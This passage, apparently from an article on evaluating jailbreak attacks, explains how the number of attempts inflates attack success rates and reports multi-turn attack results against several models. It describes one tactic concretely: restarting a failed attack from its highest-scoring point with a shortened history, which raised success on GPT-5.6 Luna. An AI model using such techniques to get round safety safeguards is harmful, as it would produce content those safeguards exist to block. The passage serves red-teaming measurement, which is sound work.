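It is also hard for outsiders to separate a model's own resistance to attacks from the effect of its safeguards. Only OpenAI can run GPT-5.6 Luna without whatever filters it applies, whereas anyone can run Llama 3.3 on its own. Such filters could explain some of the gap between the two models in Wei, Lee and Erichson's results.

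### How a 5% chance becomes 40%

The number of attempts probably causes more confusion than any other difference. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The same model could therefore score 5% in one study and 40% in another. *MultiBreak* avoids this ambiguity by reporting separate success rates within one, five and ten attempts.

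Real attempts are not fully independent, because some requests are much harder than others. If a model always answers 5% of requests and never answers the rest, the average success rate is 5% whether the attacker tries each request once or ten times. If half the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average per attempt is still 5%, but ten attempts succeed on about 33% of requests. Because these differences between requests lower the success rate of repeated attempts, 40% is the most that ten separate attempts could reach with a 5% average, provided that the attacker learns nothing from the failures.

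Wei, Lee and Erichson's results show both effects. They gave each failed attack up to five more turns. In one version, the attacker simply carried on with the same conversation. In another, the program returned to the point where the attack had scored highest and restarted from there in a new conversation, keeping only the recent messages needed to reach that score again. Here are X-Teaming's results, along with the rate that would follow if the extra turns were an independent second attempt with the same chance of success on every request:

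| Target | First five turns | Independent second attempt (calculated) | Conversation continued | Restarted with shorter history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 96.2% | 90.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 71.4% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 42.1% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 25.7% | 22.0% | 33.9% |

Continuing the conversation did worse than the calculation predicts on every model. Requests that are still unsuccessful after five turns are harder than average, and the failed messages remain in the context.

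Restarting did better than continuing in every comparison, and on GPT-5.6 Luna it beat the calculated rate by eight points. Each restart was more than a simple retry because it began from the most promising point of the failed attempt. On GPT-5.6 Luna, returning to that point reached 25.1% with the full history and 33.9% with the shorter one, so the older messages seem to have hindered the attacker. The restarts also had an advantage because finding the shorter history meant replaying parts of the conversation, and those extra messages do not count towards the five turns.

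With the same model, attack and judge, the success rate is 13.8%, 22.0% or 33.9%, depending on what the attacker is allowed to do after the first failure.
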